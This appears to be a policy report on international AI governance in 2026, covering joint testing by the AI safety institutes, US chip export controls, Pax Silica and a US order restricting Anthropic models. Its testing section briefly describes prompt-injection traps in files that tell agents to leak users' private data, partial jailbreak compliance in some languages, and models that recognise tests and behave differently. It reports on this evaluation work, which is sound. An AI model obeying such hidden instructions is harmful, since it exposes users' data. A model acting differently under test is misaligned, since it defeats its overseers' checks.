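The first test showed how easily governments can get different scores for the same model. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes how the three institutes gave Meta's Llama model a set of school mathematics problems. The American institute scored it at 96.4%, the British at 94.8% and the Singaporean at 89.9%. The teams then exchanged code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They found that they had set different limits on the length of the model's output and used different software to extract its final answer. After they corrected for this, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

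The gap was wider on a reading test, and this time no institute had made a mistake. Britain's institute scored the model at 73.3, Singapore's at 77.5 and America's at 82.7. The American institute had told the model to reason step by step and had spent longer refining its instructions, while the other two had used basic ones, so its score was closer to the model's best performance. If a law had set a pass mark of 80, the same model would have passed in Washington and failed in London and Singapore.

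The exchange of code and logs also meets the test for information sharing in practice, since each government used material from the others to correct or explain a result. The material was not very sensitive, because Llama was already public and the questions were well known.

For the second test, the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts from English. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* that Singapore ran both models in all ten languages and used another AI model to grade the answers. Native speakers at the institutes then checked the grades. Australia and Japan also reran the Mandarin and Japanese tests with a slightly different computing setup to see whether that changed the results.

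Safeguards were generally a little weaker in other languages than in English, but within about 10–15% of the English results. They were weakest against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model into ignoring its rules. In several languages, including Malay and Kiswahili, a model sometimes gave a warning and then supplied part of the harmful instructions. The institutes concluded that testers should rewrite prompts for each culture instead of translating them literally, and run each test several times. The institutes had run the tests only once in most languages and had few human graders, so small differences between languages mean little.

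The third test dealt with AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks using software tools. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, describe 158 tasks on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, or roughly 1,500 with translations. Some tasks asked the agent outright to do something criminal, and it passed only if it refused. Others were innocent requests with a trap, such as a file containing hidden instructions to send the user's private data to a stranger. To pass these, the agent had to ignore or reject the hidden instructions while still helping the user.

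The AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* reports that the agents passed about 40% of the time in English. The better agent's highest score in any language was about 57%. Scores in the earlier test of conversations had reached 99%, but the models and tasks were different, so the comparison is only suggestive. The two AI models that served as judges disagreed with human graders in about 23% and 28% of cases, and were more lenient than the humans in most languages.

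In the other half of the third test, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office gave two open models hacking exercises and varied the conditions. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process on each attempt produced almost no extra successes. Making the output more random made one model less accurate and barely affected the other. The agents also ran into bugs in the test environment on 13–40% of the tasks they failed, so the scores may understate their ability, which a government would need to know if it relied on such a score to clear a model for release.

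### Who runs the tests

Members that cannot run a test themselves have to trust those that can. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) traced what every institute did in the three exercises in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Australia, France, Japan, South Korea and the EU ran at least some tests or variations of their own. Kenya and Canada have no documented model runs.

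Kenya's contribution grew. Its staff graded answers in Kiswahili in the second test and wrote ten new fraud tasks, including phishing and impersonation, in the third. But Singapore ran those tasks on its own platform and scored them with its own instruments. The automated judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, the languages in which the network's leaders had the least expertise.

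Adan and colleagues worked from public documents, so they could not tell whether Canada and Kenya wanted to run models and could not, or had agreed to specialise. Canada is rich, so a lack of money is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Even so, the arrangement resembles the older regimes in that a few members hold the equipment and set the method, and the others contribute within it.

Britain and the United States have tested more sensitive models as a pair. In late 2024 their institutes examined OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, covering biology, cyberattacks and software development. These tests came closer than the network's to what a safety club would need, because they studied new frontier models while the developers could still act on the findings. They depended on the companies' consent and on good relations between the two governments.

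### What the members have agreed

The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out eight points of consensus and five open questions that the network's members published in February 2026. They agreed, for example, that testers should decide beforehand what they are measuring, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the tests, and state how uncertain the results are. They had not agreed on how much to publish about tests for dangerous capabilities. Canada's institute has since proposed that evaluators be open about their aims and methods but withhold details such as test questions on biological weapons. Wassenaar's members faced the same problem when their control on hacking tools also restricted researchers who report software flaws.

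The first full guidance followed in July, at a meeting in Seoul. Much of it addresses problems that the joint tests had exposed. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), published under the network's new initials, NAAIMES, tells evaluators to split their questions into three sets: a handful to explore how the model behaves, about 70–80% to refine their instructions, and the remaining 20–30%, which they must not look at beforehand, for the final score. Evaluators can then work hard to bring out a model's best performance, as the Americans did in 2024, without tuning the instructions to the questions used for the final score. They should also keep full logs, record every setting, and check AI judges against human ones.

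The guidance covers only existing automated tests, mostly of what a model can do. It leaves out attempts to break a model's safeguards, most of the special problems of testing agents, studies of whether a model helps people do something they could not do before, and tests of how likely a model is to misbehave. The omitted tests bear most directly on AI-assisted cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. The network plans to work on agents next, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

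### Has any of it become a rule?

The guidance is advice to independent evaluators and does not bind developers or governments. Voluntary standards can become binding if lawmakers refer to them in regulation, but no member appears to have written the network's methods into its law.

The EU comes closest to having a rule on evaluations. The safety chapter of its code of practice for general-purpose AI models requires evaluations to measure what they claim to measure, produce results that hold outside the test and be reproducible. A footnote in the network's guidance cites this requirement. Signing the code is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. The code dates from July 2025, a year before the guidance, so the network was following the EU on this point. But the EU's AI Office had taken part in the joint tests, which may have influenced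 its approach.

The safety clauses in the technology agreements that the United States signed with Britain in September 2025 and with Japan a month later only encourage the countries' institutes to work together on measurement and standards and to improve their understanding of the most advanced models. Neither agreement is legally binding, and neither requires companies to submit models for testing.

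Shared methods have spread further through software than through law. Several other national institutes use Inspect, the British institute's free testing program, as do independent evaluators, including some in the United States. Evaluators who use the same program are less likely to disagree for the trivial reasons that made Singapore's first score differ from America's. But they adopted it because it was useful, and could drop it at any time.

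Britain has held back from making rules. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) said the institute was not seeking to impose requirements on developers, though best practice could later feed into formal standards. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that the government wants an international agreement before it introduces a British AI law. Parliament, however, is pressing for stronger oversight at home.

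### British diplomacy in 2026

In April 2026 the British institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos and showed that it could exploit security weaknesses. The technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said afterwards that many countries were "extremely interested" in learning from the institute's work. According to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026), she planned to work with France, Germany and Canada, among others, and promised that guidance on evaluating models would follow in July. She insisted that this would not weaken Britain's relationship with the United States. The interest is understandable, since few governments had both access to such a model and the staff to test it.

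The UK's plan to work with other middle powers has produced its clearest result with Canada. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), announced on 13 October, commits the two governments to sharing information on frontier AI risks, with sensitive reports sent through the secure channels of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. They will also work on compatible standards and explore coordinated evaluations and staff exchanges.

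*Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, a commentary published by the British defence think tank RUSI, suggests that Britain and Canada adopt shared standards and testing for AI products, buy those products jointly, and later let allies in Europe and Asia join. A company could then get one certificate for several countries, which would give developers a commercial reason to meet the standard. The network's guidance gives them no such reason. The scheme would work best for products that governments buy, and would do little about a dangerous model that a company uses only inside its own laboratory.

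Andy Burnham, the prime minister, wants a much larger group. On 30 November he said that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, the forum of the largest economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

- People can direct AI, notice when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
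- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The British government has promised details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Burnham offered other countries the help of the British institute. The argument for urgency came from the institute, which warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody can reliably show they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

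The G20 includes China, India and Russia, so the compact could reach the countries that the network leaves out, but it would also have to satisfy them. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs both the United States and China on board. According to Stanciuc's *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (2026), Burnham has presented Britain as an honest broker between the powers. That role is awkward because Britain's testers depend on one of the two.

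### Access that Washington can interrupt

In September 2026, three months after an American order led Anthropic to suspend two of its models, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British institute until American agencies had reviewed them. According to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), Washington wanted to be sure that its own systems were secure before partners received the models. That is a serious concern if a model can find weaknesses in American networks. Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026) quoted another explanation, "because they're American companies", which would justify almost any restriction.

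Washington reversed its request by 11 October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), and the institute regained access after 17 days. Some of the trouble came from Anthropic. For the second time in a month, it had not submitted a model for British testing, according to Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026).

The interruption lasted only 17 days, but frontier developers now release models every few weeks, so even in that time the institute can miss the period before a release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the institute can no longer count on privileged access, and want it to develop other work, such as helping British testing firms and researching ways to verify international agreements.

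A British law requiring developers to submit models would make the institute less dependent on companies, but still dependent on the American government. If that government forbade a company to share a model, the company would have to break one country's law or stay out of the British market. Britain has more leverage if several governments make the same demand, which is a reason to prefer an international agreement. But until they reach one, the institute has to rely on goodwill, which has already failed once.

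### Should measurement come before rules?

Critics can fairly say that the network has no means of enforcement. The United States lost nothing by missing two of the three joint tests, and a member that ignored the guidance would lose nothing either. Nordhaus's work on climate clubs predicts that such groups will agree on commitments that require very little of their members, and the network's advice on how to keep test logs fits that prediction.

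Defenders reply that governments cannot enforce a standard until they can measure whether a developer has met it. The reading test supports them, since three capable institutes gave the same model scores almost ten points apart. The supercomputer controls support them too, because the measure of speed they relied on lost its meaning as machines changed. A safety threshold based on a poor test could fail in the same way, or reward developers for doing well on the test instead of making their models safer.

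That reply justifies waiting to set pass marks, but it is a weaker reason to delay rules that need no precise measurement. A government can require a developer to give testers access, report serious incidents or protect its model weights without first agreeing on how to score a reading test. The nuclear suppliers required guards and controlled access without waiting for a perfect measure of the risk of theft.

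The other difficulty is keeping pace with AI development. The network took about twenty months to produce its first guidance, which covers the simplest kind of test. Meanwhile, models have learned to recognise some tests, and according to the guidance, a model may behave differently when it recognises one. The British institute wrote in October that progress in AI had outpaced several of the practices used to manage its risks, and that dangers now appear earlier, while developers are still building a model. Even careful testers would miss these dangers if they saw only the finished model.

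## From US chip tiers to Pax Silica, 2025–2026

The network of safety institutes supplies no chips, so it has nothing to withhold from a government that ignores its advice. The United States controls chips that other governments want. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a binding rule that sorted countries into tiers and attached security conditions to large exports. The Trump administration dropped the rule, made deals one at a time, and founded Pax Silica, a non-binding coalition.

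### The three tiers

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, a week before Trump took office. The rule aimed to control where the most powerful chips and models would be and how their owners would guard them. BIS justified it partly on safety grounds. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) warned that advanced models could help people without expertise make chemical or biological weapons, and could support cyberattacks and mass surveillance. BIS also expected large benefits if approved organisations ran the models under secure conditions.

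American controls had until then concentrated on China and a limited number of other countries. The new rule required a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, but exempted some buyers depending on their country. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the rule as possibly the most ambitious piece of technological statecraft in modern history.

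| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| First | The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Norway and ten EU countries, including France, Germany and the Netherlands | Almost unrestricted |
| Second | Most of the world, including Israel, Singapore, India, Poland and the Gulf states | Capped, with more for approved data centres |
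| Third | China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and some twenty others | Effectively none |

A company belonged to the tier of its ultimate parent, so a Chinese firm's German subsidiary counted as Chinese. Officials measured the caps in total processing performance (TPP), the combined speed of the chips. *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), a summary by the law firm Gibson Dunn, gives each second-tier country's allocation as 790 million TPP from 2025 to 2027. That is about 50,000 Nvidia H100 processors. A single buyer could also import about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, enough for most universities and hospitals.

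According to Gibson Dunn, Washington believed that none of the second-tier governments had adopted export controls on AI chips like its own. Like the supercomputer tiers of the 1990s, the system therefore rewarded governments for restricting sales to other countries. The White House said a second-tier government could double its allocation by aligning its export controls, energy policy and technology security with the United States, and did not require any model testing.

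### Conditions on data centres and model weights

An American cloud company that wanted to build large data centres abroad could apply for standing approval if it accepted limits on where it put its chips. It had to keep at least half of its AI compute in the United States, and could put no more than a quarter outside the first tier and no more than 7% in any one second-tier country, such as the United Arab Emirates. No earlier American export rule had required a company to divide its own equipment between countries in set proportions.

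Companies from second-tier countries could seek a different approval, one country at a time. They had to satisfy BIS about their ownership, suppliers, staff, physical security and permitted uses, and then submit to audits and reporting. BIS set caps to keep approved companies about twelve months, or one generation, behind the compute that BIS expected the most advanced models to need.

These supplier conditions closely resembled those of the nuclear exporters, and were a serious attempt to make a buyer's access to compute depend on its conduct. But the reward for meeting them was limited. An Emirati company could have guarded its data centre perfectly and still remained a generation behind, whereas under O'Keefe's scheme a country that met the club's standards would have become a member. The conditions also dealt mainly with theft and diversion, and did not require customers to test the models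 they trained on the chips.

The research firm Rhodium Group infers in *Silent Saboteurs* that one aim of the rule was to tie emerging AI hubs to American infrastructure, norms and standards before China could make enough chips to offer an alternative. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) similarly described the rule as an incentive for businesses around the world to adopt American standards. On that reading, the rule would have spread a common standard written by Washington alone.

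The rule also controlled exports of model weights that developers kept private, if training had taken at least 10^26 operations. First-tier companies could store such weights in second-tier countries only in facilities that met security standards. BIS would normally refuse other second-tier requests, and barred the third tier altogether. BIS also claimed authority over closed models that foreign companies trained on American-controlled chips. A French developer would have had to meet American security standards before storing such a model in Brazil. Gibson Dunn doubted that BIS could enforce its claims abroad, or that every foreign developer would learn of them.

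BIS exempted any model with published weights and any closed model weaker than the best published one. The exemption made sense because nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, but it also let developers avoid the control by publishing. The export conditions did not apply to American developers that kept their weights in the United States, where a thief seeking the most advanced models would probably look first.

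### Allies in the second tier

The EU's technology and trade commissioners objected the same day. Their *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* called Europe an economic opportunity for the United States, "not a security risk". The first tier included only ten of the EU's 27 members (Law Society of Ireland, *Tougher US AI chip-export rules concern EU*). DIGITALEUROPE (2025), an industry association, complained that the rule treated EU countries and NATO allies unequally and could strain the transatlantic partnership. A data-centre company based in Berlin could have bought chips freely, while a competitor in Warsaw, in the same single market, would have faced a cap.

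The immediate harm was probably small, since few second-tier countries in Europe were close to owning 50,000 advanced chips. The complaint was more about status and what Washington might do next. Virkkunen used almost the same words again in June 2026, after the order against Anthropic's models, according to The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026).

The US chip tiers gave advocates of European computing a good argument but seem to have done little else to push Europe towards a parallel programme. In February 2025, a month after the rule, the EU announced InvestAI, a plan to mobilise €200 billion, including €20 billion for very large computing centres. But the EU had already begun equipping its public supercomputers for AI in 2024, before the tiers existed. By the time the Commission invited bids for the new centres in July 2026, the US had long since abandoned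 the rule and, as Brookings notes, the public commitment had shrunk. A government that felt cut off would more likely have increased its spending.

### Withdrawal, and deals with the Gulf

Companies would have had to comply with the Biden-era AI export controls from 15 May 2025, but that week BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. According to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025), BIS said the rule would have "stifled American innovation" and complained about the damage to diplomacy. Jeffery Kessler, the official in charge, promised to share the technology with "trusted foreign countries" and keep it from adversaries. BIS also warned companies against using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world.

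BIS said it would replace the rule, but left it formally in place, unenforced, for another eighteen months. The security conditions for second-tier data centres were therefore never tested, and nobody knows whether buyers would have met them or turned to Huawei.

Washington negotiated with individual governments instead. Trump toured the Gulf in the week of the withdrawal and announced an AI partnership with the United Arab Emirates that included a very large data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. According to the White House, the Emirati government promised to prevent the diversion of American technology and to bring its security regulations closer to American ones. It also promised to invest in, build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the Emirates. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 of the Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia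 each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 processors, provided they met security and reporting requirements.

The Gulf deals have more in common with the abandoned Diffusion Rule than the rhetoric suggests. Both demanded protection against diversion and favoured building compute on American soil, the rule by limiting American companies and the deals by having the buyer pay. The main difference is that any company could read the rule's criteria and apply, whereas a Gulf-style deal depends on what the buyer's government can offer Washington. The Emirates could offer a lot of money and electricity. A poorer country with equally secure data centres would have no obvious way to get the same terms.

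### The licences of November 2026

BIS eventually issued a narrower rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule, including the classification that had placed model weights under export controls.

BIS replaced the worldwide tiers with a list of five countries where it sees a risk that buyers will divert chips: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips there unless the recipient's ultimate parent is American, in which case they only have to report the shipment.

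The rule also restricts remote access. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that, under BIS advice dating from 2009, renting out computing power over a network did not count as an export. A Chinese company could therefore lawfully rent abroad the chips it could not import. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP, equivalent to roughly 760 H100s, to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. This applies to data centres anywhere, including in closely allied countries. Operators already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

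BIS (2026) presented the rule as a way to stop buyers from evading existing restrictions, and said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed it. Both new requirements are denial rules. The Diffusion Rule had also limited remote access by denying its exemptions to operators that sold AI computing services to third-tier customers, but it gave foreign operators a published route to approval through audited security. BIS has now replaced that route with individual licences for foreign operators, such as a Malaysian company, and an exemption for their American competitors.

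### Pax Silica's growth

While BIS was rewriting its controls, the State Department was recruiting partners. On 12 December 2025 the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed the Pax Silica Declaration, which covers the AI supply chain from minerals and energy to chips and data centres.

Washington seems to have chosen Pax Silica's first members for what they could supply. Ang (2025), in *Why Singapore is the only Southeast Asian country in Pax Silica*, quotes an economist who credits Japan and South Korea with advanced chipmaking, Australia with minerals, Israel with defence technology, and Britain with intelligence ties and a role in setting standards. Israel and Singapore had been in the Diffusion Rule's second tier eleven months earlier. So had Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which became the eighth and ninth signatories in January 2026, according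 to *Pax Silica* (Hudson Institute, 2026), the transcript of a talk by Jacob Helberg, the American official who runs the initiative. Canada had been in the first tier but still hadn't joined by the summer of 2026.

Ten more nations signed the Pax Silica declaration in one week in June, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). The EU joined that week, after France had at first opposed it. The initiative then had 24 members, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution*, from the Washington think tank ITIF, puts the total at 25 by August. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* counts 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan, and many articles mention 35. The figures differ mostly because they refer to different dates or documents.

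| Date | Figure | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 7 | Founding signatories of the Declaration | ITIF |
| January 2026 | 9 | The founders, Qatar and the UAE | Hudson Institute |
| 25 June 2026 | 24 | Declaration members, with the EU as one | The National |
| August 2026 | 25 | Declaration signatories | ITIF |
| After the June summit | 26 | 24 countries, the EU and Taiwan | Bean |
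| June 2026 | 35 | Signatories of a separate statement on AI policy | ITIF |

Without Taiwan, Bean's total matches ITIF's 25. Brookings still gave 24 in September, probably repeating the June figure. Taiwan makes nearly all the leading chips and has taken part in the initiative, but The National does not name it among the members.

### What members get

The Declaration is not binding. Members share investment opportunities, and Washington encourages them to pursue joint projects and coordinate their export controls. Helberg told the Hudson Institute audience that members were also discussing preferential access to one another's markets, starting with minerals. He said they would also need common measures against a country, evidently China, that drives down the price of a commodity whenever a competitor appears.

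He also expected them to agree on what counts as sensitive technology and critical infrastructure. He said that once they had decided to depend on one another's supplies, they would not want to learn that a foreign military owned a partner's biggest port. Unlike most of CoCom's rules, these expectations are about members' own conduct, but they concern ownership and trade.

By the summer, Pax Silica had produced few tangible outcomes beyond the statement on AI policy, according to Bean, a fellow at the think tank ORF America who supports the initiative. These included Pax Pass, a pilot in Panama to speed trusted cargo through customs, and a training scheme with Stanford University. He listed the usual criticisms, that it is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and warned that it would have to produce real projects to stay relevant.

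Signing did not guarantee chips either. In December 2025 a computing professor in Singapore suggested to Ang that membership might bring access to the latest AI technology and a cushion against supply shocks. But eleven months after Singapore signed as a founder, BIS put it on the list of five countries that need licences. Singapore's ministries said they were studying the measure and talking to affected companies and to Washington (Xinhua, 2026, *Singapore studies impact of new U.S. chip export controls*). The government insisted that Singapore was a "trusted international business hub" (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). The prime minister, Lawrence Wong, went further and offered to help American officials check how companies in Singapore use their chips (Tham, 2026, *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use, won’t allow circumvention*).

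Singapore also helped to lead all three of the safety institutes' joint tests, so if work on AI safety earned access to chips, it had the strongest claim of any government outside the first tier. Washington has a fair reason for concern, since smugglers can route goods through Singapore's trading hub, and a licence requirement is not a ban. But the safety work does not seem to have counted for anything. Other governments would conclude that they can improve their access by policing re-exports but not by testing models.

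### A statement without the word "safety"

The *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, which governments signed alongside the Pax Silica summit of June 2026, has 35 signatories and deals directly with how members should regulate AI. The text from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs is about a page long.

It has three priorities. Under the heading "Promoting Pro-innovation Regulation", the signatories support policies that advance innovation and investment, and aim for a "pro-growth regulatory environment" in which businesses and citizens can test, deploy and scale AI. They plan to cooperate on energy, minerals, skills and chips, and to look for ways to export their AI technology together. They also want to help private companies invest across borders, build data centres, get more compute, and develop both open and closed models.

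The word "innovation" appears eight times and "trusted" six, while "safety" and "risk" do not appear. "Secure" appears once, beside "trusted", to describe the AI ecosystems that companies and citizens should be free to build. "Security" appears only in the phrase "economic security". Testing is mentioned once, as something that builders and start-ups should be able to do in a friendly regulatory climate, whereas in the safety institutes' guidance it is how an evaluator finds out what a model can do.

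Nothing in the text requires a government to repeal a rule. The signatories only "support", "aim", "plan", "seek" and "intend". The EU's AI Act still applies in every EU country. A regulator could also argue that sensible safety rules are pro-innovation because they build public trust, as the British government argues about measurement. The silence might mean only that diplomats kept to subjects on which 35 governments could agree.

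Helberg's comments make that charitable reading harder. Announcing the statement, he said governments should approach AI through "the lens of opportunity" and not primarily through restriction. In January he had said that Washington was working to coordinate deregulation with its partners. MLex also read the text as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. So the initiative has produced a shared position on domestic AI regulation, which CoCom never attempted, and that position points towards fewer rules. It will probably have little effect on laws, since it has no more force than the Declaration.

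### Is supply-chain security a form of safety?

Governments describe the Declaration mainly in terms of security. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents the EU's signature as a commitment to advance "AI and supply chain security". Helberg listed secure infrastructure and the protection of sensitive technology among the initiative's aims. In June he said the administration saw the dangers of AI "through the prism of threats to our critical infrastructure and cyber security".

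A defender of Pax Silica can argue that this kind of security is itself a safety measure. Criminals or a hostile government that stole a frontier model could remove its safeguards, however thoroughly the developer had tested it. Tracking chips in transit makes smuggling harder, and the parties to any future agreement on dangerous training would need to know where the chips are. Bean thinks that data from Pax Pass could help enforce export controls on AI chips. Reliable supplies might also reassure governments that would otherwise start parallel programmes. As a further example, Helberg said that Washington had carefully managed the release of its most advanced models so that nobody would use them to attack friendly countries.

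Much of this argument is right, and it applies best to misuse and theft. It applies little to a model that deceives its own developers, or one that a member's company releases without adequate tests, because a laboratory can get its chips on time from trusted suppliers and still be careless. Pax Silica also lacks the parts of the Diffusion Rule that would have supported the argument best. Under that rule, BIS would have checked who worked in a second-tier company's data centre and how well its owner guarded it, whereas Pax Silica's declaration is non-binding and gives inspectors no right of access.

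The European Commission also justified signing by saying that cooperation would contribute to the EU's "tech sovereignty", shortly after it adopted a package of measures under that name. The EU saw joining an American-led club as compatible with trying to depend less on foreign suppliers. Brookings likewise advises middle powers to work within Pax Silica on supplies and alongside it on AI models.

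### China's organisation and the American letter

China has been building its own coalition. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. It had 38 members a month later, according to *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026). Pax Silica can't have caused the Chinese plan, because Li proposed it five months before Pax Silica existed, though years of American chip controls may have made the organization more attractive to the governments that joined.

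China's central idea is "digital sovereignty". A Chinese position paper for a United Nations meeting in July argued that every country may choose its own path of technological development. At the Shanghai summit, President Xi Jinping said that no single country should monopolise AI. The message suits governments that resented the tiers. China has few advanced chips to spare, but Brookings notes that anyone can already get Chinese open models, some near the frontier, at very low cost. But sovereignty is a poor basis for common safety rules, because a government that claims the right to choose its own path can also refuse inspections.

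Kazakhstan, which has large reserves of minerals that chipmakers need, was the only country known to have joined both groups. It signed the Pax Silica Declaration in June, as the first Central Asian member, and then entered the Chinese organisation. Its decision alarmed Washington, according to a Reuters report of 14 August summarised in *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026).

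Reuters obtained a draft State Department letter to the 35 signatories of the June statement. Officials wrote that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". They called the Declaration a commitment, not a mere subscription, and said that governments could not combine it with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The draft did not mention China.

The letter would have had an odd legal basis. At least ten of its 35 addressees had signed only the statement, not the Declaration, and the State Department described the statement in terms of a "common purpose" and a "shared vision". The Declaration isn't binding either, so officials were trying to make it exclusive after governments had joined on looser terms, whereas CoCom's members had known from the start that they were taking sides.

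Brookings worries more about the word "duplicative", which is broad enough to cover a joint project between Japan, South Korea and Europe that has nothing to do with Beijing. If Washington applied it that way, the club would discourage its own members from reducing their dependence on it. That would limit the number of competing programmes, which is a gain in the race model, but it would also confirm the fear that makes governments want them.

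It is unclear whether the State Department sent the letter. The draft had no date, and the department refused to comment on what it called "purportedly leaked" documents. Reuters could not establish when the letter would be sent or whether the text would change, and Brookings discussed the draft on 8 September without confirming that the letter had been sent.

### A channel between Washington and Beijing

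The most direct contact on AI dangers came from talks between the United States and China, not from either bloc. In September 2026, after a summit, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America (2026) noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that no written statement from the talks included this.

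The dialogue is too new to show whether either government will pass on anything useful. But it does count against the simplest version of the parallel-programmes hypothesis, in which rival clubs stop rivals from talking. The two governments opened it a month after the draft letter became public and kept talking in the same month that BIS cut Chinese companies' access to rented chips. Similarly, the nuclear suppliers brought in the Soviet Union in 1975 while CoCom was still restricting exports to it. But that group also included Britain, France and Japan, whereas the new channel has only two parties. If China reported an AI accident through it, Japan and Britain would learn of the accident only if American officials told them.

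## The June 2026 US order that cut allies off from Anthropic's models

Allies depend on the United States for AI models as well as chips. The US government can cut off access to models much faster, because most customers use models over a network, on computers the developer controls. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred foreigners from Anthropic's two newest models, and customers in every allied country lost access within hours.

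### Eighteen days

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against misuse. It released Claude Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, only to vetted members of Project Glasswing, a programme in which companies and agencies use the model to find and repair weaknesses in important software. A few days earlier, after weeks of negotiation, Anthropic had offered the EU access to Mythos, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

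The dates below come mainly from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) and a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | A presidential order creates a voluntary scheme for developers to show frontier models to the US government before release |
| 9 June | Anthropic launches Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
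| 12 June | The Commerce Department requires a licence for any foreign national to use either model, and Anthropic shuts both down worldwide |
| 15–17 June | G7 leaders discuss access to American models at their summit in Evian, France |
| 26 June | Commerce lets selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | Commerce drops the licence requirement for both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns to users worldwide, while Mythos 5 remains limited to vetted organisations |

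Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, and it took effect immediately. In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times (2026), which cited a copy seen by Bloomberg.

### Why a ban on foreigners shut out everyone

Under the US "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that citizens and permanent residents are exempt. If a German engineer on a temporary visa used Fable 5 in San Francisco, that would have counted as an export to Germany. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff, including some researchers the company might have needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

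Anthropic would have had to know each user's nationality to comply without a shutdown, but it said it had no reliable way to check this in real time. An internet address or payment card suggests where a customer lives, but a French citizen living in Boston would look American. Many firms also build a model into their own tools, which send it requests automatically. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned that a foreign employee using such a tool could trigger the rule without logging in to Anthropic's service.

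Lawyers also doubted that using a model remotely counts as an export. The user receives an answer, but the model's weights stay on the developer's computers. The Commerce Department had advised three times between 2009 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the department already had that power. Mayer Brown also found no precedent for the order's reach. One of the two powers cited in the order concerns military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but the order applied to every foreigner.

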